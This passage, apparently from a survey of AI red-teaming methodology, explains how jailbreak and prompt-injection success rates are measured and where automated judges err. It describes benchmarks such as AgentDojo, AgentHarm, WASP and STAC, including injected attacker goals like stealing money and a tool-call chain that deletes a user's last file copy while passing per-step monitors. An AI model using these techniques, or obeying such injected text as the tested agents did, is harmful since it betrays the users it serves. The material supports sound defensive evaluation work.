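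Either way of counting can be appropriate, depending on the attacker. The best of many tries matters to an attacker who can retry without consequence, while the single-attempt rate better fits one who loses the account after a few suspicious messages. Public competitions often use a third measure, dividing successes by all the attempts that participants made.

### "Harmful" requests that break no policy

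Even when two rates are of the same kind, the requests may not represent what they are meant to. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests, ten for each of 16 categories that the big providers' policies restrict. Without any attack, models complied with 31% to 52% of them overall, and with 80% to 94% in categories such as adult content. Rates this high could mean either that the models were very unsafe or that the requests weren't very harmful.

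Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and judged many of them harmless. The adult category included a request for tips on using dating apps and a question about how adult content creators manage their online presence. For political activities, Chu and colleagues had reported a success rate above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 "despite OpenAI's explicit prohibition". Under the policy that was probably in force at the time, complying would clearly have been a violation for one of the ten requests behind that figure, borderline for seven, and clearly not a violation for two.

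Several of the ten requests asked whether the model could do something, such as write campaign material, without naming a candidate or a cause. A model that said yes and asked for details had done nothing the policy forbids. In Chu and colleagues' published example replies, Llama 3 refused the one request that was a clear violation. The 83% from repeated sampling was measured on the same 160 requests, so it probably overstates how often repetition produces real harm.

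Benchmarks can also develop this problem as they age. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that newer models still comply with some of JailbreakBench's unmodified requests, and suggests that developers' updated policies may no longer forbid them.

### How a judge's errors distort a comparison

A judge can make two kinds of mistake. Its true positive rate, TPR, is the share of real successes that it marks as successes. Its false positive rate, FPR, is the share of failures that it also marks as successes. With one try per request, the rate a tester should expect to see is

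E(ASR) = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α)

The first term counts the real successes that the judge catches, and the second the failures that it wrongly adds.

Chouldechova and colleagues consider two systems that attacks truly defeat half the time, so α = 0.5 for both, and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. The measured rates are nevertheless 60% and 46%. Error rates that produce these figures are a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 on one system, and 0.76 and 0.16 on the other:

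0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60

0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46

The systems are equally safe, and the 14-point gap comes entirely from the judge. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy or standardising the test wouldn't expose the problem, because both systems faced the same judge and its overall accuracy was the same for each.

The choice of judge can change which model looks safer. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) had eight judges mark the same 1,040 replies from Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B under GCG attacks. By human labels, the attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time against Llama 2 and 5.0% against Llama 3, which is no real difference. Llama 3 looked safer under HarmBench's classifier, which put the rates at 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3, but less safe under OpenAI's moderation tool, which put them at 3.5% and 7.7%.

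The counts behind these rates match the formula. HarmBench's classifier caught 17 of the 22 real successes against Llama 2 but only 10 of the 26 against Llama 3. Most of the 16 it missed against Llama 3 were misinformation, such as fake news and fake reviews. OpenAI's tool flagged 34 Llama 3 replies that the human labels didn't count as successes. Nearly all were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons.

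One author supplied all the human labels, and only the gap from OpenAI's tool remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Wan and colleagues also found that all eight judges gave a higher success rate to an attack that removes the model's internal refusal signal than to GCG, by 58 to 91 percentage points. AutoDAN's success rates on HarmBench, 75.0% against Zephyr and 0.5% against Llama 2, differ by a similar margin, so judge error is unlikely to explain the gap. The ranking of the three sizes of Llama 2 is much less certain because their rates are within eight points of one another.

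Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that judge error also explains why HarmBench's success rates fell as replies got longer, since adding words to the end of a harmful reply rarely makes it harmless. They also cite tests by Andriushchenko and colleagues that show a reversal like the one Wan and colleagues found. With a rule-based judge, one attack's measured success rate was 24% against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a ChatGPT judge, the rates were 64% and 36%.

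### How reliable judges are

The most pessimistic result comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), in which four judges did only slightly better than chance at matching human labels on replies from four open models under five attacks. But people labelled only the 6,642 replies that StrongREJECT's judge had already flagged as harmful, and the accuracy figures come from a subset with equal numbers of replies that people labelled harmful and harmless. This leaves out the plain refusals that most judges get right, so the finding applies to contested replies, and a judge's accuracy over a whole test would usually be much higher.

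Contested replies matter most for attacks that try many times. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, independently each time, then 392 harmless replies have a 98% chance of producing at least one false "success". An attack called Best-of-N makes up to 10,000 tries per request. People rated only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged replies in the study as harmful. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of all the attacks, but it had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flagged replies that people confirmed as harmful. This correction removes false alarms but can't add the successes that the judge missed, because people checked only the flagged replies.

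Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, reports more favourable results from testing six judges on 400 labelled replies, including refusals. The best judge, JADES, splits each request into smaller questions and scores the reply on each. It agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time, with a false positive rate of 5.8%. StrongREJECT's method agreed 89.5% of the time. The team that built JADES also built this set of replies, which may favour JADES, but JADES also came first on a second set from another team.

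On that second set, which contained no refusals, JailbreakBench's judge was 85.5% accurate, but only 64.7% of the replies it marked as successes were real successes.

HarmBench's classifier appears in all of these studies, and its agreement with people depends heavily on the replies it has to judge.

| Who tested it | Replies | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | HarmBench's own validation set | 93.2% |
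| Mu | 400 replies under five attacks, refusals included | 88.3% |
| *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* | Samples from ten experiments, four of them chosen for doubtful automatic labels | 82.0% |
| *A Coin Flip for Safety* | Flagged replies to plain requests, half of them harmful | 45% on Llama 3.1 8B, 58% on Gemma 27B |

So a judge's accuracy, like a model's success rate, is not fixed, and even the style of a reply can change it. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* that restyling the same content raised a judge's rate of missed harms by up to 24 percentage points.

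Two judges can also agree on most replies even if one of them never detects compliance. In *The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026), eight language models sorted the same 900 replies into refusals, evasions, compliance and gibberish. The share they marked as compliance ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. On another 900 replies, from a different target, Llama 3.1 8B found no compliance, while the reference judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, found 128 cases. The two still agreed on 78.0% of the replies, because most were refusals and both labelled them correctly.

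The small judges had classed compliant answers as evasions. Bin Safi's instructions described fiction and disclaimers as signs of evasion, and several of the attacks wrap harmful answers in a story. Without the three small judges, the highest compliance rate on these two sets of replies was two to three times the lowest, instead of more than twenty times. That difference is still large enough to change the ranking of attacks of similar strength. Bin Safi recommends that every study report how many replies its judge put in each class, which would have revealed the zero without extra work.

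Judges disagree partly about what counts as harm. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own. Most of the rest took a definition from earlier work or left it to the judge. When researchers haven't defined harm, nobody can tell whether a judge's odd verdict is an error or reflects a different standard.

### Correcting a rate for judge error

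If testers know how often the judge errs, they can solve the formula for the true rate:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the formula in this form, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator after a 1978 paper. For the two equally safe systems in the example, the estimator correctly gives the same rate: (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.5 for one and (0.46 − 0.16) / (0.76 − 0.16) = 0.5 for the other.

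Testers have to estimate the two error rates from replies that people have labelled. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains how to do this and how to calculate a confidence interval for the corrected rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is poor. With a TPR of 0.55 and an FPR of 0.45, the denominator is 0.10, so one percentage point of noise in the measured rate changes the corrected rate by ten points.

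Reusing one set of labels for several models also assumes that the judge errs equally often on all of them. That assumption failed in the figures from Wan and colleagues, where HarmBench's classifier caught 77% of the real successes against Llama 2 but 38% of those against Llama 3. A correction based on Llama 2 alone would have made Llama 3 look safer than it was.

The correction does not work for a judge that never reports a success. Llama 3.1 8B had a TPR and an FPR of zero against Bin Safi's reference judge on the second set of replies, so the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

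### Which recommendations carry over to agents

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that testers define what they are measuring, compare only probabilities of the same kind, check that complying with each request would be a violation, and report the judge's errors separately for each target and attack. They worked with text replies to single prompts, but the two conditions don't depend on that setting, and all four recommendations also apply to agents.

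Defining success takes more care with an agent, because an attempted action, a completed one and a harmful result are different events. Software can check some of these directly, for example by confirming whether an email was sent. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the limits of a task, uses such checks first and has a judge review only the runs in which they find no violation. If the checks find violations in 10% of runs and the judge flags 20% of the rest, the combined estimate is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20, or 28%. Because the judge flags too many runs, *ScopeBench* also reports an estimate corrected for the judge's errors and treats the rate from the checks alone as a lower bound.

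A judge that has to read the record of an agent's actions can make errors at least as serious as one that assesses text. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that assessed a working transaction agent and detected only about a fifth of the kinds of failure people had found. An attack success rate of 0% from such a judge gives almost no information about the true rate.

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, gave judges the same agent records with the safety policy reworded but its meaning unchanged. The rewording reversed up to 9.1% of verdicts, beyond those that changed when the same prompt was rerun. Between 18% and 43% of all reversals were on cases that human annotators had found clear. A newer and larger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed no excess reversals, so the problem may shrink as judges improve. Until then, two studies that word the same policy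 differently may not be comparable.

The number of attempts also affects success rates for agents. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested whether hidden instructions could make an agent carry out five malicious tasks. In its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance, at least one of 25 would almost certainly succeed. The average reached only 80%, so some attacks must have kept failing however often the testers repeated them, as some text requests do.

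The mildest of the five tasks was sending a harmless email to a stranger, and the most serious was stealing and deleting the user's files and demanding a ransom. Averaging them mixes trivial outcomes with disastrous ones, so CAISI recommends reporting each task separately. For agents, checking how serious each task is corresponds to checking whether requests labelled "harmful" are actually harmful.

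Test conditions can matter even more than the number of tries. Saban (2026) notes in *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* that published success rates of 42% to 98% against agents that operate a computer come mostly from retired models or the weakest model in each study. Hand-written attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in a web browser succeeded in none of 140 multi-step trials, which puts the true rate below about 2.6% with 95% confidence. When the same models worked as coding agents, hand-written attacks hidden in the skill files they loaded succeeded up to 100% of the time.

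## Testing agents in simulated environments

Testing a chatbot requires a prompt and a judge. When the target has tools, the tester also has to build a mock environment for them to act on, such as an inbox of invented emails or a bank account with invented money. After the agent attempts a task, the tester scores what happened to the environment as well as what the agent wrote.

### How AgentDojo works

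*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests indirect prompt injection in four mock environments, each with its own tools, ordinary user tasks and attacker goals. Pairing every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment produces 629 security cases.

| Environment | Tools | User tasks | Attacker goals | Cases | Example of a user task | Example of an attacker goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
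| Workspace | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 | Count today's appointments | Email a security code to the attacker |
| Slack | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 | Invite a colleague | Send a colleague a phishing link |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 | Book a cheap, well-rated hotel | Book the most expensive hotel |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 | Pay a bill | Send money to the attacker |

A case runs as follows:

1. AgentDojo loads the environment's data and puts the attacker's text where an outsider could plausibly have written it, such as the body of an email. Each user task comes with a correct sequence of tool calls, which AgentDojo uses to choose places that the agent will actually read.
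2. The agent receives the user's request and calls tools until it finishes. Some user tasks take up to 18 calls. The tools really do change the data, so a sent email appears in the mock outbox.
3. Two short programs inspect the result. One checks whether the agent did the user's task, and the other whether it achieved the attacker's goal.

AgentDojo reports three measures. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent solves when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which the agent solves the user's task without harmful side effects. The targeted attack success rate is the share of security cases in which the attacker's goal is met. All three are needed because an agent that does nothing would have a perfect attack success rate of 0% but would score zero on both utility measures.

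Debenedetti and colleagues tested ten models with one generic injected message, which they reused for every goal. Figures for six of the models follow, in percent.

| Model | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.2 | 51.2 | 33.9 |
| GPT-4o | 69.0 | 50.1 | 47.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66.6 | 52.5 | 11.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 34.5 | 18.3 | 20.0 |
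| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 33.9 | 34.7 | 8.4 |
| Command-R+ | 25.4 | 25.1 | 1.0 |

Command-R+ had by far the lowest attack success rate, but it was also the least useful model. By the definitions above, a run can't count as a success for both the user and the attacker, so about 74% of Command-R+'s runs under attack achieved neither aim. The two most useful models were also the two easiest to attack. But ability doesn't fully explain the differences in attack success, because Claude 3 Opus was almost as useful as GPT-4o and its attack success rate was less than a quarter as high.

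Attack success against GPT-4o also varied widely, which the single figure doesn't show. Attacks in the Slack environment succeeded 92% of the time, perhaps because the attacker had written much of what the agent read there. Attacks never achieved one travel goal, which was to have the agent book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal details to the attacker. The agent often did only one of the two, which would still harm a real user but counts as a failed attack.

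The wording of the injection affected the success rate more than almost any other factor. Three other wordings from earlier work succeeded against GPT-4o in only 4% to 6% of cases. When the testers counted a case as a success if any of the four wordings worked, the rate rose to 57.6%. Addressing the agent by the wrong model's name cut the success rate roughly in half.

Changing the harness affected the attack success rate more than most differences between models did. Debenedetti and colleagues had GPT-4o choose the tools it would need before it read any outside text, then removed the rest, which lowered the attack success rate to 7.5%. An agent asked only to read emails can't be tricked into sending one if it has no tool for sending them. The protection fails when the user's task needs the same tools as the attack, as it did in 17% of the cases, or when the agent can't know in advance which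 tools it will need.

AgentDojo has since grown to more than 900 pairs of tasks and goals, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), and government testers have also adopted it. Researchers still often use it to compare models. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026), for instance, used it to test 13 models from six providers.

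### Two tests with different attackers

*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024), released three months before AgentDojo, tests the same kind of attack without a working environment. It combines 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 cases. Thirty of the instructions cause direct harm, such as unlocking the user's front door, and the other 32 steal data. Each case begins just after the agent has fetched a product review, shared note or similar item containing the injection, and the tester checks what the agent does next. For data theft, the agent must fetch the data and then send it, so GPT-4 makes up the result of the first tool call.

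GPT-4, prompted to act as an agent, carried out the attacker's instruction in 24% of cases, and in 47% when a stock phrase was added to reinforce it. Adding the same phrase lowered the rate for Claude 2 from 11.4% to 3.4%. A version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to use tools followed the reinforced instruction in 7.1% of cases.

These rates leave out invalid outputs, such as replies in the wrong format. If an agent produced 100 outputs, and 40 were invalid and 12 carried out the attack, its rate would be 12/60, or 20%, instead of 12%. Leaving out invalid outputs keeps an agent from seeming resistant to attack just because it often fails to function, but the rate then describes only the runs in which it did function.

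*Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (Zhang, Huang et al., 2024) tests ten agents, each in a different setting, such as finance or autonomous driving, with 400 tasks and over 400 tools. The attacker can add malicious tools to the agent's toolkit, alter the user's request, plant false records in the agent's memory or insert text into its standing instructions. An attack succeeds if the agent uses the attacker's tools. The most successful type of attack worked 84.30% of the time on average across 13 models.

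The 84.30% is hard to compare with the other results because it assumes the attacker can rewrite an agent's standing instructions. Such an attacker has already bypassed most of the agent's protections, whereas the attacker in AgentDojo can only leave a message for the agent to find. Zhang and colleagues argue that the assumption is realistic because people buy prompts and tools from strangers. That may be true of some users, but that figure then applies to them and not to someone whose agent reads a hostile email.

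### Telling refusal from incompetence

As Command-R+ illustrates, a low success rate on harmful tasks in tests of agents can mean that the agent refused or that it tried and failed. HarmBench avoided this ambiguity by counting attempts. Tests that check the environment have the opposite bias, because they count only the tasks the agent finished.

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) is a test that separates the two. The attacker is the user, who openly asks for something harmful. The test has 110 basic tasks in 11 categories, including fraud, harassment and cybercrime, and rewording them brings the total to 440. Each task requires two to eight different tools, usually in a particular order.

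Each task has its own marking scheme. For a request to order a forged passport, the scheme checks whether the agent called the right tools, called them in the right order, and emailed the right person. A model judge then decides only whether the email asks for the passport. The agent gets partial credit if it passes some of the checks, and the harm score is the average over all tasks.

A separate judge records refusals. Every harmful task has a harmless counterpart that requires similar work, such as reporting a lost passport to a consulate. An agent's score on these counterparts measures how well it does this kind of work when it has no reason to refuse.

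Let r be the share of tasks that the agent refuses, a its average score on the tasks it doesn't refuse, and b the partial credit it picks up on tasks before refusing. Then

harm score = (1 − r) × a + r × b

An agent can get a low harm score because r is high, which is what a developer wants, or because a is low, which only shows incompetence. The results with a jailbreak template include a near-perfect example. All figures are percentages.

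| Model | Refused | Harm score | Score when not refusing | Score on harmless twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.6 | 72.7 | 84.2 | 89.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.7 | 68.7 | 81.9 | 82.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 41.7 | 45.7 | 77.1 | 66.8 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 42.3 | 23.3 | 39.0 | 39.7 |

Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.0 Pro refused almost equally often, but Gemini's harm score was about half as high. Its score on the harmless versions of the tasks shows that it scored lower because it was a less capable agent. A more capable model with the same refusal rate would get about twice Gemini's harm score.

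The harmless twins also show whether a jailbreak makes the agent perform worse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.9% on the jailbroken harmful tasks it didn't refuse and 82.0% on the harmless ones, so the template didn't measurably reduce its performance, as many of the jailbreaks that Souly and colleagues tried on chatbots did. This comparison works best when refusals are rare. Without the jailbreak, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 85.2% of the harmful tasks, so its 91.0% score on the rest comes from a small and probably unrepresentative group.

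Many models carried out harmful tasks without a jailbreak. Mistral Large 2 refused 1.1% of the plain requests and had a harm score of 82.2%. Andriushchenko and colleagues also rewrote some of the tasks as questions that a chatbot could answer without tools. GPT-4o refused 72.7% of the chat versions and 50.0% of the agent versions. With the jailbreak template, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 72.7% of the chat versions and 29.5% of the agent versions. These results are fairly direct evidence that a good score on text can overstate how safe the same model is with tools, although one of the eight comparisons went the other way and all these models are now old. The researchers suspect that developers had concentrated their refusal training on chat.

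### Web agents that start an attack and don't finish

*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) tests agents that use websites, and measures separately whether an attack starts and whether it is completed. The tests run on isolated servers, with copies of GitLab, where programmers share code, and a forum like Reddit. The attacker is an ordinary user of the site who can post an issue or a comment but can't change the page's layout or create pop-ups. There are 21 attacker goals, such as deleting the user's project or changing the email address on the user's account. Combining each goal with two user tasks and two ways of delivering the injection gives 84 cases.

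A model judge reads the agent's reasoning and actions and decides whether the injection diverted it from the user's task. A program then checks the website to see whether the agent achieved the attacker's goal. Depending on the model and harness, injections diverted agents in 16% to 86% of cases, but agents completed the attacker's goal in only 0% to 17%. OpenAI's o1 had the highest rates of both. One set-up with GPT-4o mini was diverted more than half the time and never completed an attack, but it finished the user's easy task in only 29.8% of cases.

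Evtimov and colleagues call this "security through incompetence". If they are right, attacks should succeed more often as agents improve. Later work has complicated this explanation. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) points out that the user's tasks in WASP take one or two steps, while some of the attacker's take many. An agent may therefore appear to resist only because following the injection is too much work. According to *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026), an agent can also complete one of the user tasks without reading the text containing the injection. Both studies changed the tasks. The first varied how many pages away the attacker's goal was, and the second made the user's request depend on the contents of the issue.

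*ceLLMate* (2025), which describes a way of restricting what browser agents may do, avoids the problem differently. Its developers considered WASP's fixed attacks too weak to test a defence, so they replaced the hijacked agent with scripts that carried out the attacker's actions. This assumes that the model always obeys the attacker, and tests only the software around it. The result doesn't depend on how capable the model is or how easily it is fooled, but it also doesn't show how often a real attack would get an agent to attempt those actions.

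The most recent scores don't show the rise we would expect if only incompetence had protected earlier agents. *ANGLER* (2026), another test of web agents, also separates engaging with an injection from completing its goal. Agents engaged with pop-ups in 52.4% of cases and completed the injected goal in 17.1%, a gap much like WASP's. But across four kinds of attack planted in web pages, GPT-6.1 Sol engaged with at most 5.4% of any one kind, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 with at most 2.3%. Both are much more capable than the agents of 2025, and they seem to have ignored the attacks rather than tried and failed to carry them out. They were still vulnerable to direct prompt injection, which doesn't rely on planted page content and succeeded 32.5% and 32.9% of the time. An agent's resistance to one route of attack is therefore weak evidence that it will resist another.

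### OS-Harm and its judge

OS-Harm (Kuntz et al., 2025) gives the agent a whole desktop computer to operate. *Agentic AI Security* (2025), a survey, describes it as a test of office applications and file operations that scores both the agent's accuracy and its safety. OS-Harm has 50 tasks for each of three threats: a user who wants to do harm, a prompt injection by a third party, and mistakes the agent makes without any attack.

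The original test relies on a model judge that reads a record of each run. People have also labelled one run of every task, and *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) reproduced the published comparison between their labels and the judge's. The two agreed on 84% of the 150 runs, but the judge again missed many unsafe runs, identifying 39 of the 61 that people had labelled unsafe (64%).

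Most of the judge's errors were in runs with a malicious user. People judged the agent unsafe in 41 of these 50 runs (82%), while the judge flagged only 26 (52%). For injections, the judge's total was close to the human count, at 10 against 12, but two of its ten flags were false alarms.

### Checking the environment or reading the record

Debenedetti and colleagues chose to score attacks with programs rather than a model judge because the attacks are instructions hidden in text. An injection that works on the agent might also work on a judge that reads the same text. A program that checks for a transfer to the attacker's account doesn't follow injected instructions, and it always gives the same verdict on the same outcome.

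The weakness of predefined checks is that somebody has to predict what harm will look like. A check that watches one folder for a stolen file will miss the file if the agent saves it elsewhere or under a different name. Setia and colleagues examined four tasks that gave the agent a harmful aim without naming a specific target. The benchmark's own checks caught one of the four harms, while a model judge that could explore the environment caught all four.

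They also compared a judge that explores the environment with one that reads only the record of the run, using the same model for both. The three sets of runs came from OS-Harm and two other mock environments. In 127 runs with real harm where both judges gave a verdict, both caught the harm in 66, only the judge exploring the environment caught it in 33, only the judge reading the record caught it in 10, and both missed it in 18. Flagging a run if either judge objected would have caught 86% of the harmful runs, compared with 78% for the first judge alone and 60% for the second.

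A judge can miss unsafe behaviour when the evidence isn't in what it examines. If an agent emails a routine presentation to a group, the record of its actions looks normal, and only the membership list would show that the group includes an outsider. If an agent deletes a file, a judge that inspects the environment afterwards may have no way of knowing that the file existed. The environment also contains no trace of an agent that agreed to do harm and then changed nothing.

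Combining the two increased false alarms on the 86 harmless OS-Harm runs from 6, with the record alone, to 15. Giving a single judge both sources didn't work as well, because it investigated less. On OS-Harm, the judge made 24.1 tool calls per run with access to only the environment and 12.6 when it also had the record. *OpenSkillRisk* (2026), which tests agents on risky add-ons, reports a more extreme case. Its Gemini 3 Flash judge had access to the evidence files but used no tools in 64.5% of its completed verdicts.

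The agent writes part of the record, which creates another way to mislead a judge that reads it. Setia and colleagues varied the description of the task while keeping the harmful command and its result identical. The judge reading the record caught four of six harms when the description was neutral and one of six when everything was described as authorised. The judge reading the environment caught all six in both cases. Six runs are too few to establish that there is an effect, let alone its size, but the difference is in the expected direction.

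Model judges do much better with a narrow question. In *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), people described exactly what would count as harm in each of 250 tasks. A GPT-4o judge using these descriptions agreed with human labels almost perfectly for one agent (a kappa of 0.945) and nearly as well for another (0.864). AgentHarm's marking schemes also use narrow questions, and use the judge only for what a program can't check. The best evidence from these studies favours using programs to check facts that the tester can specify beforehand, and asking a judge narrow questions about the rest.

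### What the simulations leave out

An attack in these tests is usually one piece of text with one goal. AgentDojo may place the same message in several spots, but it pairs each user task with a single attacker goal, and InjecAgent uses a single poisoned reply. AgentDojo also starts every task with no history. A real assistant may keep its history for days, so an injection could have no effect until the user asks for something that requires the tools the attack needs. Debenedetti and colleagues mention this possibility but don't test it.

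The attacks in these environments are mostly fixed. *AgentDojo* calls a static set "unsatisfactory" and lets testers add their own attacks, but its stock attacks are still static, so a defence that does well against them can fail once an attacker adapts. The user tasks also become outdated. AgentDyn, a newer test described in *StepGuard* (2026), has longer tasks that require the agent to change its plans. Some of its third-party text contains instructions that the agent should follow, so a defence can't succeed by ignoring all such text.

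Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared eight earlier tests, including all six described here, in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* They found that none required the attack to stay hidden in the agent's final message to the user. Concealment matters because a user who reads that the agent has emailed a stranger can at least respond, for example by changing a password. The eight tests also didn't cover coding agents.

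Simulated tools make the tests cheap and safe, and a full run of AgentDojo's security cases on GPT-4o cost about $35. But AgentHarm's tools are small functions with no side effects, some of which check for a keyword and return a prepared answer, and Andriushchenko and colleagues describe the tasks as proxies for harm. Because scoring depends on the simulated tools, a tester can't easily substitute a commercial product with its own tools and permission prompts. The benchmarks' scores therefore describe a model in a simple loop rather than in the harnesses people use.

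The attacker's goals also tend to be obviously harmful, such as sending money to a stranger or deleting a project. A model trained to be suspicious of such requests can do well on all of these tests and still be vulnerable to a tool-chain exploit.

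## Harm spread over a chain of tool calls

Suppose a user asks an agent to compress a patent application into a ZIP archive to save space. The user then asks it to delete the original, since the archive contains everything. Finally, the user says the disk is filling up and asks it to delete all the ZIP files. By carrying out all three requests, the agent deletes the last copy of the document.

The example comes from *STAC*, a study by Li, He and colleagues (2025) of what they call sequential tool attack chaining. People often compress files, remove duplicates and clear out old archives, and an agent that refused to help would be of little use. The loss comes from doing all three to the same file in this order. If the agent had cleared out the archives first, the document would have survived.

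### When every step passes inspection

*SEAM* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer, states the condition formally. Let I be the user's instruction, and o₁ to oₙ the screens that the agent sees while carrying it out. The function harm is true if a careful human reader, given only what is in the brackets, would judge that the action harms the person it is for. Every task in the test must satisfy three conditions:

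harm(I) = false

harm(oᵢ) = false, for every i

harm(I, o₁, …, oₙ) = true

For example, one page might mention that a guest is allergic to nuts, another that a cake contains almonds, and a third that the cake is for that guest. A monitor that checks each page separately for harm will never raise an alarm, because no single page is harmful. Making the monitor more accurate on single pages doesn't help. The same is true of the file example, with tool calls in place of pages.

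A check on a single call can account for what earlier calls left behind, so a monitor doesn't have to reread the whole history before every call. For example, when the third request arrives, the harness could check whether any archive holds the only copy of a document.

A harder problem is that the same chain can be harmless. The three requests may read the same whether the patent application belongs to the user, who wants it gone, or to the user's employer. In the second case, the agent has helped to destroy someone else's property. A test made up only of harmful chains would reward an agent that refused every bulk deletion. *SEAM* therefore gives each task a harmless version, in which one changed fact makes the action safe. It also has a version in which the pages stay the same but one sentence states the harm outright. An agent that refuses this version but completes the original can recognise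 the harm when told about it, but either didn't infer it from the facts or didn't act on it.

### The STAC experiment

Li and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, used language models to produce 483 cases, each a chain of two to six tool calls that ends in harm. One model planned the chain, and another run of the same model tried every call in a simulated environment and repaired those that failed, so that the chain could be carried out. According to *HASTE* (2026), which reuses the cases to test a defence, 390 are set in four environments from SHADE-Arena, an extension of AgentDojo. The other 93 use simpler environments from another benchmark, Agent-SafetyBench.

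The attacker is the user, as in a jailbreak. The researchers ran the early steps in the environment beforehand and gave the agent under test a prepared conversation in which it seemed to have done them itself. An attacker model then had up to three turns to get the agent to make the last call, and could revise its approach after each reply. A judge model counted a case as a success only if the agent fully achieved the goal.

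The attack's average success rate across eight models was 80.0% on the first attacking turn, 88.9% by the second and 91.2% by the third. Seven models ended above 91%. Magistral Small reached only 77.8%, although it rarely refused. Li and colleagues attribute its lower score to limited ability, which also made weak models look safe in the single-injection benchmarks.

They also tried two other attacks on the 390 SHADE-Arena cases. In X-Teaming, which they adapted to tools, several models cooperate to draw harmful text out of a chatbot over a long conversation. It had a success rate of 61.5%, compared with 72.8% for a single request for the final goal and 95.1% for the full chain. They concluded that spreading the intent over several harmless-looking steps is critical for getting past a model's safety training.

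Instructions in the agent's prompt gave little lasting protection. The team tried four on GPT-4.1, and the best told the agent to weigh the harms and benefits of each call in light of the whole conversation. This cut the attack success rate on the first attacking turn from 87.4% to 58.6%. By the third turn the rate was back at 86.7%, compared with 93.4% without a defence, and the agent's refusal rate had fallen from 29.8% to 5.8%.

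### What the chain adds to a single request

The main evidence that the sequence matters is that the chain of tool calls worked 95.1% of the time, compared with 72.8% for a single request. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because most of these harms didn't need a chain.

The single request failed in 27.2% of cases, but the agent explicitly refused it in only 0.5%, the same share as for the chain. Nearly all of the failures must have had some other cause. The most likely cause is that the environment wasn't ready, since an agent can't destroy the last copy of a document by deleting archives if nobody has archived the document and deleted the original. If so, the chain did better mainly because it put the environment into the right state, and much less because it hid the attacker's intentions. However, a response counted as a refusal only if the agent recognised the malicious intent and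 declined, not if it hesitated or asked for confirmation.

The single request also had only one turn, while the chain's figure appears to include up to three. The second and third turns added an average of 11 points across the eight models, which is half the gap.

The comparison with X-Teaming is no better. The adapted version let the agent act only once after each user message, whereas an agent facing the chain could act up to ten times. An agent that must find a file before deleting it would often need more than one action. X-Teaming did worse than a single request, which suggests this restriction held it back.

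GPT-4.1 planned the chains, directed the final attack and judged the results, and it was also one of the eight targets. It judged that fewer than 2% of the attacking prompts looked harmful. This is part of the evidence that the attack is stealthy, although GPT-4.1 had itself written those prompts to look harmless. The other evidence is that agents refused in fewer than 4% of cases, but they rarely refused the single request either.

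The main limitation of the STAC experiment is its prepared history, which replays the early steps and leaves only the last one to run live. The experiment therefore measures whether an agent will finish a chain that it seems to have begun, and an agent that would have stopped at the second step has no chance to do so. For a similar reason, *ChainCaps* (2026), which tests a defence against harmful combinations of calls, reports live runs separately from replays of recorded attacks, since replays leave out the model's own refusals and changes of plan. All eight models in the STAC experiment also date from 2025 or earlier.

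### Running the whole chain on newer models

In *X-AgentRed*, Jung, Wang and colleagues at Meta (2026) removed the prepared history. They simulated 30 connected services with 914 tools, including email, payments and team chat. They used STAC's method, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the planner, to generate 250 new chains, and had four 2026 models carry them out from the first step. The attacker had up to three further turns after the opening request. The chains led to harm in 6.0% to 14.0% of cases, with an average of 10.5%.

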